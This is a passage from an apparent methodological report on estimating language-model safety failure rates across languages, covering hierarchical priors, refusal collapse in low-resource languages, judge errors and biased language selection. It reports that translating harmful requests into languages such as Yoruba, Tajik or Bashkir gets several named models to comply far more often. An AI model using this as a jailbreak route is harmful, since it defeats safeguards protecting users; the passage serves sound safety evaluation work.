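Their review of earlier work also reports that classical methods tend to underestimate the variance between groups when there are few groups, often substantially for yes-or-no outcomes such as safe or unsafe. This error is dangerous because underestimating σ_f makes the limit for untested families too low. One rule of thumb in the review, based on simulations by Maas and Hox, is to have 10 groups to estimate the effects of known characteristics, 30 to estimate the variance between groups and 50 to estimate the uncertainty of that variance. These simulations used simple models with continuous outcomes, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

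Bayesian methods may need fewer groups. *How few countries will do* re-ran simulations that had indicated a need for 50 to 100 countries and found that about 20 were enough with Bayesian estimation. Its models relate several survey answers to one another and are more complicated than the one here. Even 20 families is more than most multilingual safety benchmarks cover.

### Leaving the answer to the prior

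A Bayesian analysis avoids an estimate of exactly zero by weighting every possible value of σ_f by how well it fits the data. It also requires a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value was before the test. The data outweigh any reasonable prior when there are many families, but the prior may largely determine the result when there are few.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American school test scored from 200 to 800. Eight schools had each measured how many points their coaching added, and Gelman estimated how much the true effects varied between schools. He considered 100 points a realistic upper limit for the standard deviation of these effects. A uniform prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, gave a sensible result, with most of the probability below 20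 points. An inverse-gamma prior, then a common choice because it simplifies the computation, pulled the estimate towards zero, even in a version meant to have no influence.

Gelman then repeated the analysis with only three of the eight schools. With the uniform prior, values far above 100 points now had substantial probability, because three schools provide too little data to rule them out. With one or two schools, this prior would have given no usable answer. Gelman instead used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, so huge values are unlikely but still possible if the data support them. He set its scale at 25 points, a little above what he expected.

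He recommends a uniform prior in general and something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also argue for replacing the inverse-gamma with the half-Cauchy as the default. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, mostly gave less bias. Inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

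Even with this advice, the choice of prior still matters for a safety limit. Suppose a tester measures one language from each of six families. The six log-odds have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.22, as expected from the invented population, and the tester knows that σ_l is 0.7. The table gives the 95% upper limit for a language from an untested family under four priors on σ_f. A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, and it gives large values much less probability than a half-Cauchy does.

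| Prior on σ_f | Median of the prior | Upper limit, untested family |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 22% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.0 | 34% |
| Uniform | none | 49% |

The same six measurements give an upper limit of 15% or 49%, depending on the tester's prior. Gelman's rule allows a uniform prior with six families, but it concerns estimates of the spread and of the effects in the groups studied. An upper limit for a new group depends on how much probability remains on large values of σ_f, where the priors differ most. With only three families and the same spread, the limit would exceed 40% under the half-Cauchy prior and 99% under the uniform prior.

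With 50 families and the same observed spread, the limits from the last three priors would differ by only a few percentage points. The narrow half-normal prior would still give a limit of about 16%, because it puts so little probability on values of σ_f near 1 that even data from 50 families would not outweigh it.

The tester in this example could also avoid using a prior. Each of the six languages comes from a different family, so the spread of their results includes family and language effects, and the ordinary prediction formula with the t distribution gives a limit of about 42%. The hierarchical model is more useful when some families have several tested languages and others have one, as in XL-SafetyBench. Both approaches assume that effects are normally distributed, and a heavier-tailed distribution of family effects would raise the limits further.

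### Reporting the sensitivity

A developer who publishes only the 15% figure presents an assumption as a test result. The analyst can prevent this by choosing several priors before seeing the data, fitting the model with each, and publishing all the limits, as in the table above.

Readers also need to see each prior expressed as failure rates, since few people have an intuition for a standard deviation in log-odds. If σ_f is 0.1 and the mean is −3, about 95% of families have typical rates between 3.9% and 5.7%, which assumes that family makes almost no difference. If σ_f is 1, the range is 0.7% to 27%. Calculating such ranges from the prior before fitting the model is called a prior predictive check, and most safety testers who ran one would find a scale of 0.1 hard to defend.

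Gelman plots each prior for σ_f together with its posterior. If the two curves nearly coincide, the data have added almost no information about σ_f. He regards any default prior as provisional, to be changed if the results contradict something the analyst knows. In a safety evaluation, a developer may find a high limit implausible for the wrong reasons, so changing the prior needs a safeguard. Publishing both the original and revised results would let others judge the change.

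When different priors give limits from 15% to 49%, a developer can base the claim on the highest limit from any prior that independent reviewers consider reasonable. If that limit is too high to be useful, the developer can test more language families or restrict the claim to the tested ones, where the choice of prior matters little.

### Where such models have been used

Linguists have used hierarchical models to decide whether a pattern holds for languages in general or only in a few families. In *A Bayesian Model for Discovering Typological Implications*, Daumé and Campbell (2009) looked for rules such as "languages that put the object before the verb have postpositions". They used the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database that then covered 2,150 languages and 139 features, with about 16% of the entries filled in. It contained half a dozen varieties of German, which a model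 that ignored language families would have counted as independent languages.

Daumé and Campbell's hierarchical model gives every point on a family tree of languages a number for how strongly a rule holds there. The root has the number for all languages, the next level has those for the 38 major families, and the levels below have those for subfamilies and single languages. Each number below the root is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the number above it. Their model has the same structure as the one in this section but with more levels, and it uses the same variance at every step down the tree, whereas σ_f and σ_l can differ.

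To compare the models, they hid a random 10% of the database, predicted the missing entries and repeated this 100 times. The hierarchical model clearly beat the one that treated languages as independent. But a second hierarchy, which grouped languages by their position on the map, did about as well as the family tree, even though languages close together on the map were often far apart in the tree. The result is therefore better evidence for grouping languages in some sensible way than for grouping them by family.

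The test also provides little evidence about untested families. Because the hidden 10% of entries were chosen at random, nearly every family still had most of its entries in the data. Predicting a missing entry for Dutch from data that include German is like predicting a new language in a tested family, where the limits were narrow and almost independent of σ_f.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has done the most to promote hierarchical models in AI testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for fitting them. It groups results by benchmark, subject area, task and AI model, but not by language.

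One analysis covers only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding, with a 95% range of 44% to 49%, and at 84% on reasoning, with a range of 83% to 85%. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the coding and reasoning estimates, and its range is wide enough to include both. An evaluator with many more English prompts than Telugu ones could use the same approach to keep English from dominating the average.

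Luettgau and colleagues also used the narrow prior from the table above, a half-normal with a scale of 0.1, for the standard deviation between subject areas. The two areas turned out to be 1.8 apart in log-odds, a standard deviation of about 1.3, but a simplified calculation suggests that the prior would hold the estimate near 0.35. This did no visible harm because each area had enough questions to estimate its accuracy from its own data, but it would have mattered if they had predicted accuracy in a third, untested area. A tester who copies these settings to predict untested language families would get limits that are far too low.

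Luettgau and colleagues mention prediction as a direction for future work. Their examples include using earlier models by the same developer to estimate what a new AI model can do, and using automated tests to predict the results of studies with human participants.

A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The closest competitor was the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of results at random and recalculates the estimate each time. Both methods account for the grouping, but the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the multi-step tasks, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to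 the amount of data.

Stability is a weaker recommendation than it seems, because a strong prior makes estimates stable whether or not they are right. But the cluster bootstrap has a more basic weakness for untested families, because it resamples only the six tested families and so can never include one worse than all of them. The hierarchical model can represent such a family, although the probability it assigns to one depends on σ_f and the prior.

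Researchers outside the institute also use these methods. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses three levels (scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated runs) to separate random variation between runs from real differences between tasks.

None of the multilingual safety evaluations discussed so far models family effects or predicts results for an untested family. XL-SafetyBench, the institutes' joint exercise, Gaikwad's experiment and *IndicSafe* all report results for the languages they tested. Uppadhyay and colleagues came closest. They treated languages as random and used family as one of several features to explain differences between them, but they studied accuracy rather than safety.

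The languages an evaluation should test depend on which untested languages it is meant to cover. To predict results for another language in a tested family, it needs several languages from that family. Predictions for a language in an untested family depend on the two variances only through their sum, σ_f² + σ_l², and one language from each of 20 families estimates this sum much better than five languages from each of four.

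## Languages in which safety fails almost completely

Tests have found languages with failure rates far from all the others. Such languages are practically impossible under the hierarchical models, which assume that failure rates, in log-odds, follow a bell curve. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open-weight models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. One of the models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, complied with 56.6% of the prompts in Yoruba, a West African language, but with between 0.4% and 7.9% in the other 13 languages. A bell curve fitted to the log-odds of only those 13 rates would have put the 95% upper limit for the next language at 9.5%.

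A collapse is a failure rate in one language far above what one would expect from the other languages. The 57.0% failure rate for Arabic in XL-SafetyBench is slightly higher than Gemma's rate in Yoruba, but it is not a collapse, because the rate is 52.8% for Korean and 34.5% even for English.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests it had refused in English when they were translated into languages with little digital text.

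### Understanding a request without refusing it

The main explanation for collapse is that a model learns a language well enough to follow requests in it, but its mostly English safety training has no effect in that language. Researchers look for evidence of this in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts text into. They average these numbers over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many harmless ones. They call the difference the refusal direction, and adding it to the model's representations makes the model refuse more.

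Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were nearly parallel, so the model seemed to use the same refusal mechanism in each language. But harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English, which weakens the signal that triggers a refusal.

Their 14 languages included only one with very little digital text, Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more and tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers of the two largely understand each other, so safety can fail almost completely even in a language whose close relative has far more digital text.

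Ivanova then strengthened the English refusal direction while the model processed prompts in the other languages. Compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation that a missing refusal signal causes part of the failure, but it doesn't explain the compliance that remained in Bashkir and Tajik. In those two languages and in Yoruba, the refusal directions weren't parallel to the English one, which limits the claim of a universal mechanism to languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

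Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, separate two ways refusal can fail. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the internal activations of three small models. This method can show that information about harmfulness is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers did well even where the models complied with many harmful requests, so the information was present but did not lead to a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the models' later layers, which suggests that the information was missing.

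Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set of harmful questions, then wrote versions adapted to local culture. If e is the English refusal direction and t is the same difference between harmful and safe prompts in another language, the retained share is

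(e · t)/(e · e),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean that the English signal is fully present, and 0% that it is absent.

Their main table covers three models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. With direct translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and it was negative in six of those. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results. Native speakers who read the answers found cases such as a fluent Swahili response from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, so poor command of the language can't explain every failure.

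These results don't give a failure rate. Oppong and colleagues considered automatic judges too unreliable in these languages, so they calculated how likely each model was to produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average was about 1%, but a model can refuse in other words or in another language, and the main results don't include a comparable figure for English. All the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The internal measurements are correlations, and they may be distorted because the models split Amharic words into many fragments. The exception for Swahili is also uncertain, because Ifebi and colleagues found that all three of their models, including a Llama, separated harmful from harmless prompts unusually poorly in Swahili.

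### Ten clean languages

Suppose a model fails on 80% of prompts in 5% of languages and on 2% in all the others. Its average failure rate across languages is 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A random sample of ten languages has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of the high-failure languages, and a sample of thirty still has a 21% chance. A tester whose sample misses them measures a failure rate of about 2% in every language and concludes that languages hardly differ.

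If one of the ten sampled languages is collapsed, which happens in 32% of samples, the sample average is 9.8%, and if two are, it is 17.6%. No sample of ten can have an average near the true 5.9%, so the usual margin of error around the average is meaningless.

The tester's conclusion about other languages depends on the statistical model. Suppose the ten tested languages have an average log-odds of −3.89, or 2%, with a between-language spread of 0.3, both known exactly. A normal model assumes that the other languages follow the same bell curve. A Student-t model uses a similar curve with thicker tails, which get thicker as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets lower. A two-group mixture assumes that most languages follow the bell curve but that safety has collapsed in an unknown share of them, here to a failure rate of 80%.

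| Model fitted to ten clean languages | 95% upper limit for a new language | Share of languages with a rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.2% | practically none |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.0% | 0.05% |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | 12% | 2.4% |
| Mixture, prior average of 1% collapsed | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Mixture, prior average of 5% collapsed | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Mixture, every collapsed share equally likely beforehand | 80% | 8.3% |

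All six rows fit the ten measurements about equally well. Under the normal model, a rate of 50% is 13 standard deviations from the average, so a collapse is effectively impossible. The Student-t model allows for collapses, but their predicted frequency depends on the degrees of freedom, which cannot be estimated from ten similar values.

The mixture is at least explicit about what is unknown. For the three priors in the table, which have the form of a beta distribution, the expected share of collapsed languages after k clean ones is

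1/(1 + b + k),

where b is 1 for the prior that treats every share as equally likely, 19 for the prior with an average of 5%, and 99 for the prior with an average of 1%. Adding 1 to b has the same effect as testing one more clean language. A tester who chooses b = 99 instead of b = 1 has therefore added 98 imaginary clean languages to the ten real ones. The estimated average failure rate is 8.5% with b = 1, 4.6% with b = 19 and 2.7% with b = 99. After thirty clean languages, the expected collapsed shares are 3.1%, 2.0% and 0.8%, so the prior still matters.

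The data have so little influence because a clean sample is likely whether or not any languages have collapsed. The probability of ten clean languages is 100% if none have collapsed and 60% if 5% have. A tester who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should still give the 5% case a probability of 37% after ten clean languages and 18% after thirty. Without any prior, the upper bound on the collapsed share after ten clean languages is 25.9%.

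In a mixture model, the upper limit for one new language stays below 4% as long as the probability of a collapse is clearly under 5%, but jumps to 80% once that probability passes 5%. A developer who uses such a model should therefore report the probability of a collapse itself, along with the limit for the other languages.

The normal model still predicts poorly when the tested languages include one in which safety has collapsed. If nine languages have failure rates of 2% and one has a rate of 80%, the usual prediction formula fits a single bell curve to all ten and gives an upper limit of 46% for an untested language, well below the 80% already observed.

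The sharp division into two groups is an assumption, though results from Ifebi and colleagues support it. They tested 18 languages with plain translations and three kinds of altered text, and in nearly every combination the models either mostly refused or mostly complied. But their figures for one model, Aya, are hard to reconcile with each other. It mostly complied in 95% of the combinations for the five languages with the least text, yet its average failure rate for plain translations into those languages was only about 35%. Other results lie between the groups, such as Ivanova's 24.7% for Belarusian. Wang and colleagues measured 25.0% for Japanese and 29.2% for Korean in Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 82.9% of prompts in Yoruba. A more realistic mixture would let the rate vary among collapsed languages, but a tester whose sample includes no collapsed language has no data on that variation.

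### Extreme value theory

Engineers who design flood defences face a similar problem, since they need to know the height of floods that are rarer than any on record. They use extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in a sample without assuming a shape for the rest. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold follows approximately one family of curves. The probability that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

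(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ, the tail index, sets how quickly the probability falls. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which falls by the same factor each time y increases by a fixed amount. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly and extreme values are more likely. If ξ is negative, the values have a finite maximum.

The theory requires values that come from one distribution and are independent or nearly independent. The threshold must also be high enough for the approximation to hold, and enough values must lie above it to estimate σ and ξ. A sample of ten or thirty languages is too small to meet both of these threshold conditions. In the example with 5% collapsed languages, only a threshold above all the ordinary languages would isolate the tail that matters, and a sample of ten contains an average of 0.5 languages from that tail. With a lower threshold,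 the tester would measure how ordinary languages vary.

Even without a separate group of collapsed languages, data from thirty languages give almost no information about the tail index ξ. With m values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√m. Suppose ten of thirty languages have failure rates above 3%, with σ = 0.5 in log-odds, and the best estimate of ξ is 0. The standard error is then 0.32, so the 95% range for ξ is about −0.62 to 0.62. The table shows the failure rate that one language in 300 would exceed.

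| Tail index ξ | Rate exceeded by 1 language in 300 |
|---|---|
| −0.62 | 6% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.62 | over 99.9% |

The formula for the standard error is unreliable with only ten values. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100 languages above the threshold, which would mean testing about 300 languages if a third of them were above it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, while users send billions, so the worst prompt in use will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues measured the probability p that a given prompt produces a specified harmful output. Even for prompts that the model nearly always refuses, p can be slightly above zero. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000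 prompts. They assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fitted that line and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. This supports the warning about normal models, since a curve fitted mainly to typical cases tended to underestimate the worst ones.

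Going from ten languages to the 7,170 in Ethnologue is an increase of about 700 times, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. But they started with at least 100 prompts, whereas in a sample of ten languages the ten highest values are the whole sample. They also drew their test prompts and the larger set from the same source, whereas testers usually choose languages with more text than the ones they leave out. Extrapolation also requires a continuous tail, so that moderately bad languages indicate how bad the worst ones are. If collapse has a separate cause, such as a refusal signal that never reaches its threshold, the rates in ordinary languages may contain no sign of it.

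The method also requires languages to be independent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds a risk threshold as 1 minus the product of each prompt's probability of staying below it. For 100 languages, each with a 1% chance of collapse, the same formula gives a 63% chance that at least one collapses. If the languages instead formed 20 independent families of five, and all the languages in a family always collapsed together, the chance would be 18%, but each collapse would affect five languages.

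A tester could make extreme value theory more useful by testing many languages with few prompts each, perhaps 100 prompts in each of 300 languages. This would easily detect a failure rate of 80% in any of them, because a few dozen prompts are enough to distinguish 80% from 2%.

### What tests of many languages show

The largest published academic test with a rate for each language shows wide differences but few signs of near-complete failure. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, produced many variants of each and translated them into 59 languages. They tested eight open models, most of them newer and larger than those in the studies of refusal directions. The highest failure rates for translated prompts were around a quarter, such as 25.8% for Olmo 3.1 32B in Albanian. The worst language differed between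 models: Zulu for Qwen3.5 27B (1.2%), Basque for Gemma 4 31B (10.3%) and Hungarian for Apertus 70B (24.0%).

The distribution for Apertus v1.5 8B, a smaller and newer model in the same series, looks at first like a mixture. Its median rate is 1.4%, and 55 of the 59 languages are at 6.8% or below. The other four are Swahili (8.4%), Zulu (9.0%), Hausa (11.1%) and Yoruba (15.5%). A random sample of ten of the 59 languages has a 47% chance of missing all four.

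In log-odds, however, most of the skew disappears. The 59 values have a mean of −4.22 and a standard deviation of 1.01, which puts Yoruba 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 values drawn from a normal distribution would on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A normal model in log-odds therefore describes the top of this distribution quite well, and Yoruba's rate is not a collapse, even though it is 11 times the median.

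The same model comes closer to failing almost completely in a language when prompts mention local groups, institutions or events. On these prompts, it failed 38.6% of the time in Hausa and 21.2% in Yoruba, but no more than 0.6% of the time in 32 of the 58 languages tested.

Neuwinger and colleagues did not choose their languages at random. Most of the 59 are European, only five come from sub-Saharan Africa, and neither Tajik nor Bashkir is included. The results are good evidence that safety doesn't collapse in several recent models when the language has at least a moderate amount of text, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of languages with less text. One language model judged all the answers, although two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the main results on 5,000 responses.

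Welo Data, a company that offers multilingual evaluation services, reports a larger study in its December 2025 article *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*. The study tested ten models in English and 78 languages with little digital text, and it covers more than 210,000 responses, or roughly 266 per model in each language. The share of unsafe responses was up to 25 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English, depending on the model.

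Welo Data's article gives no rates for single languages, and its averages could conceal a collapse in some of them. An average rise of 25 points could mean that every language rose by 25, or that 31% of them rose by 80 and the rest not at all. The article does report that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in Indo-European languages with similarly little text. In log-odds this is a difference of 0.47 to 0.64, which would raise a failure rate of 20% to between 29% and 32%. Differences of that size fit an ordinary hierarchical model. The company says its automatic grader agreed closely with human experts, but the article gives no agreement figures by language.

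### Whether a collapse is real

Some apparent collapses in safety come from how the evaluator counts failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scottish Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guaraní and scored the answers in three ways. On Llama 2 7B, the jailbreak success rate was 0.92 when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. It was 0.50 when a classifier trained on human preferences scored the answers, and 0.02 when a language model checked whether they were specific and convincing.

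Many of the answers were useless. For another model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 answers that the classifier's selection step had picked, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

Each of the three scores counts a request as successful if the best answer among the four languages passes, so none of them is a failure rate for a single language. If the languages were independent and equally weak, a rate of only 47% in each would give a combined rate of 92%. Nguyen and colleagues also had no human labels to show which evaluator was most accurate, so the score of 0.02 could be too low.

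The same doubt applies to much of the evidence for collapse. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Ifebi and colleagues all counted any answer that the WildGuard classifier did not label a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues first removed incoherent answers, but they checked only the language, the characters and whether the answer had at least 20 characters. An answer that merely translated the request back into English would pass. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24% and a separate attack success rate of 16%. These studies therefore show clearly that refusal can collapse in a language, but they are weaker evidence that the model then gives harmful help at the same rate.

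Measurement errors can also hide a collapse in safety, because an answer without harmful content is not always a refusal. In an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers labelled non-harmful, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that process both text and images, calls this pattern "robustness-by-failure". Several languages with little available text had low rates of unsafe answers but also very few refusals.

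A fixed limit on answer length adds to the problem. Many non-English scripts need more tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, so the limit cuts off more answers in those scripts. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a limit of 768 tokens and points out that this lowers harmfulness scores outside English, because an answer that stops early is less specific. The limit has little effect on refusal counts, since a refusal usually comes in the first sentences.

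Translation errors also vary by language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared results for four African languages. Measured failure rates rose by 20 points in Afrikaans but by only 1 point in Kiswahili, and Marx and Dunaiski attribute these differences to translation quality.

Judging errors distort the between-language spread in a predictable way. Suppose the true failure rate in a language is p, the judge detects a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. The measured rate is then

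ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f).

If s and f are the same in every language, the measured differences between languages equal the true differences multiplied by s − f. A judge with s = 80% and f = 5% reduces a true spread of 10 percentage points to 7.5.

If the judge's errors differ between languages, they can create a spread where none exists. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 2% in every language and the judge detects 90% of them, but it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in half the languages and 5% in the other half. The measured rates are then 2.8% and 6.7%, which looks like a between-language spread of 0.46 in log-odds. The judge's errors can also make a language in which safety has collapsed look ordinary. If the true rate there is 80%, but the judge detects only 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the measured rate is 8.2%.

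Such errors are likely to differ between languages. In the institutes' joint exercise, the model judge's disagreements with human annotators varied by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports results from that exercise, describes answers in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili that began with a warning but sometimes went on to give partial harmful instructions. A judge that classifies the warning as a refusal would miss these failures.

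More prompts don't help, because the errors recur at the same rate. To estimate s and f, the tester needs people who read the language to label a sample of answers. The true rate is then (m − f)/(s − f), where m is the measured rate. For a safe model, the result depends heavily on f. With s = 90%, a measured rate of 2.8% corresponds to a true rate of 2.0% if f is 1%, but to 0.9% if f is 2%. To estimate an f of about 1% with a standard error of half a point, people need to check roughly 400 safe answers in each language.

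Checking for a collapse requires reading far fewer answers. If a judge flags 80% of answers in one language and 2% in the others, a native speaker can read 30 of the flagged answers to tell whether they contain harmful help or merely repeat the request. To find a collapse the judge missed, native speakers would also have to read some answers labelled safe, including in languages whose rates look normal.

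## When the tested languages were not chosen at random

Evaluators tend to choose languages that have available translators, existing prompts or many customers. A model has usually learned from more text in these languages, and its developer has more reason to include them in safety training. The model may therefore be safer in the tested languages than in the untested ones, and upper limits on its failure rate may be too low if they are calculated as if the tested languages were a random sample.

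### How a language gets into a test

A test in a new language needs people to translate the prompts and check the answers. Mustafa and Wu report that translators for RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic text in 28 languages, earned 19 to 54 US dollars an hour. More than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages. Machine translation is cheaper but often needs correcting. For LinguaSafe, another benchmark, language models and people reworked the translations, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

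Institutions, as well as money, influence which languages are tested. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali have some of the most extensive test sets made by native speakers, and Mustafa and Wu link this to dedicated institutional investment. The institutes' joint exercise also covered several languages of the participating countries.

Once a benchmark exists, later studies tend to reuse its languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations, but its prompts come from MultiJail and cover only ten languages.

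Leaving out difficult languages can even change which of two models looks safer. Yong and colleagues reprint the percentage of harmless responses from four older models in up to ten languages. Llama 2 has no figures for Arabic or Bengali, and it averages 77.5% over the other eight. Vicuna averages 69.3% over all ten, so it looks less safe, but only because its average includes low figures for Arabic (43.4%) and Bengali (18.4%). Over the eight languages that both models share, Vicuna averages 78.9%, slightly more than Llama 2.

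### Repairing the languages in the test

Developers test models partly to find faults and fix them, which creates a second bias. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts in each of 100 languages. The developer draws ten at random, measures 20% in each, and adds safety training in those ten until their rate falls to 2%. If the training has no effect on the other 90, the average over all 100 languages is 18.2%, but retesting the same ten gives 2%. Even if the training also halves the rate in the other 90, the average is 9.2%. Choosing the ten at random doesn't prevent this bias, because the training made them unrepresentative of the rest.

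To test for this bias directly, researchers would need to compare languages that received safety training with similar languages that did not, but few developers publish enough about their safety training to allow this. The nearest evidence in Mustafa and Wu's review concerns filters, which are separate models that flag harmful text. CultureGuard, built from training data in nine languages, did 31% better than safety models trained only in English. WildGuard, whose own benchmark is in English, scored 78.9% on Singlish, a creole based largely on English, but 2.3% on Tamil, on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. Both results are consistent with safety training working best in the languages it covers. But there is less text in Tamil than in English, which could also explain the low Tamil score, and a filter's accuracy does not measure how often a chatbot fails.

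Tests often cover the same languages as the training data, which hides the problem. DuoGuard, another filter, is based on a model that supports 29 languages. Its initial training data were in English, French, Spanish and German, and its evaluation covered only four languages, all with plenty of text available.

A developer could measure the effect by taking 20 languages that have had no safety training, adding training in ten of them chosen at random, and comparing the two groups. Until that is done, developers should at least publish the rates from before any repair alongside the later ones.

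### What the results show without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate what incomplete data show when nobody knows why some of them are missing. For languages, the calculation is short. If a tester measures an average failure rate m in k of N languages, and the unknown average in the rest is u, the average over all of them is

(km + (N − k)u)/N.

Without assumptions, u could be anything from 0 to 100%. For the ten languages in XL-SafetyBench, m is 44.8%, and Ethnologue's count gives N = 7,170. The average over all languages therefore lies between 0.06% and 99.92%. Narrowing this range to ten percentage points would require testing 6,453 languages.

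Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, because the people tested for the virus were not chosen at random. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. Without assumptions about untested people, the range of possible values for the share ever infected was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

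The range is much narrower for an average weighted by use. If 90% of users' prompts are in the tested languages, and the model fails on 2% of those, its overall failure rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, whatever its failure rate in the other languages. This result is useful for the typical user, but the model could still fail on every prompt in the untested languages.

### Random choice within groups

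Manski and Molinari recommend starting from weak assumptions that most people would accept, then adding stronger ones and showing how each narrows the range. For languages, one possible assumption is that the tester's choice was as good as random among languages with similar amounts of digital text. The tester can then average the rates within each group and weight each group's average by its number of languages.

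Suppose the target population contains 20 languages with a lot of text, 30 with a moderate amount and 50 with little. The tester has measured an average rate of 3% in eight languages of the first group and 8% in two of the second. The plain average of the ten rates is 4%. Weighted by group size, the average over the first two groups is

(20 × 3% + 30 × 8%)/50 = 6%.

This correction reduces precision because the two languages from the second group now carry 60% of the weight. If rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in the first group and 3 in the second, the standard error rises from 0.5 points for the plain average to 1.3 for the corrected one.

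Reweighting can't help with the third group because the tester has no data on it, so the average over all 100 languages could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. A developer can estimate the third group's average by assuming that languages with little text behave like those with a moderate amount, but the tests provide no support for this additional assumption. The developer can instead limit the claim to the first two groups.

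The assumption is also doubtful within groups. Researchers commonly class Bengali as having few digital resources, although it has about 230 million native speakers. A tester choosing from that group is far more likely to pick Bengali than a language with 5,000 speakers. Factors other than the amount of text also matter. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* considers weak language ability, mistranslation and mismatched concepts as explanations for the safety gap, and concludes that it has several connected causes.

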